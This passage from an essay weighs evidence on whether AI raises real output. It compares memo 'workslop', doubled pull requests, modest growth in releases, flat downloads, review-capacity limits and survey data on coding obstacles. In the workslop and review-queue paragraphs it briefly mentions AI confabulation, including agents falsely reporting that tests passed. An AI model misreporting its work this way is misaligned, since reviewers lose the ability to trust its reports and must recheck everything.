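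Recipients also had to guess whether a colleague had used AI, and people wrote empty memos long before language models existed. BetterUp sells a remedy for the problem, so it benefits from a high estimate. Still, the survey describes lost time among recipients that most other studies would miss. If an employee saves an hour by sending an unchecked report and two colleagues each spend 45 minutes making sense of it, the company loses half an hour, but a study of the sender would record a gain.

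Workslop is a broader category than confabulation. An accurate memo can still be useless if it leaves out context the reader needs. The survey doesn't separate invented facts from empty text, although invented facts are probably harder to deal with, since the recipient didn't see the prompt and may not know which parts came from the model.

### More code, fewer extra releases

Company records show what people produced, without relying on memory or guesswork. In a July 2026 study of 802 developers, He and colleagues found that the developers' pull requests had risen to 2.09 times the baseline. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for others to review and add to a project.

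Doubling the number of pull requests doesn't necessarily double their total value. If the additional ones are worth half as much on average as the original ones, total value rises to 1 + 1.09 × 0.5, or about 1.5 times the baseline. Developers may also split their work into smaller pull requests when an agent prepares them. The count therefore can't confirm the value gains in METR's survey, even though the numbers are similar.

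Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. There was no corresponding increase in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

By the highest estimate, developers did 2.8 times as much coding for 1.3 times as many releases, or about 2.2 times as much coding per release as before. Correcting faulty code could account for some of the extra activity. If it accounted for all of it, developers would be spending about 54% of their coding activity on repairs they didn't need to make before AI, which seems too high. In the JetBrains survey, fewer than half of developers said they spent more time correcting or rewriting AI output. In METR's first trial, with much weaker models, reviewing and cleaning up AI output took 9% of developers' time. These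 figures make it unlikely that repairs account for all of the extra activity, but they don't rule it out, because neither measures coding activity.

Limited review capacity is a more plausible cause of a large gap. Suppose a team submits 100 pull requests a month and can review up to 130. If AI raises submissions to 209, the team can finish only 30% more work, and the queue grows by 79 pull requests a month. This would happen even if all the code were correct. But confabulation could make the queue longer, because reviewers who can't trust an agent's report that the tests passed have to check for themselves. A company could estimate this effect from its own records by comparing how long reviewers spend on pull requests with and without false claims.

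Coding is also only part of making software. In Atlassian's survey, the most common obstacles were looking for information (51%), meetings (50%) and switching between tasks (45%), according to IT Masters Mag. Coding has never appeared on the company's list of main obstacles. Faster coding doesn't remove these delays, whether or not the code contains errors.

Some of the additional activity may have had little purpose. In the same survey, 60% of developers said their organisation treats AI use as a sign of productivity, and 41% admitted that they sometimes use AI more than necessary because they feel it is expected. Measured activity in such a company could rise without any increase in useful work.

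Weak demand explains the flat downloads better than errors do. People usually discover a program's bugs after downloading it, so faulty code would be more likely to show up in complaints and abandoned apps than in download counts, although bad reviews could put off later users. The simpler explanation is that many of the new releases were programs few people wanted, since AI makes it easier to produce another note-taking app but doesn't increase the number of people who need one.

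Counts of downloads and releases also leave out software that its makers never intended to publish. Among developers in Stack Overflow's 2026 survey who used AI to build software in-house, 74% had made small scripts or automation tools, 66% had worked on tools for their team, and 54% had developed products for customers, according to ITmedia's *PythonでもSQLでもない、2026年「最も使う言語」 Stack Overflow調査が映す“定番回帰”とAIとの距離感* (2026). A script that saves one team an hour a week is valuable, but nobody else will download it. It may also never get an independent review, so a false result could stay in use for a long time without appearing in any record.
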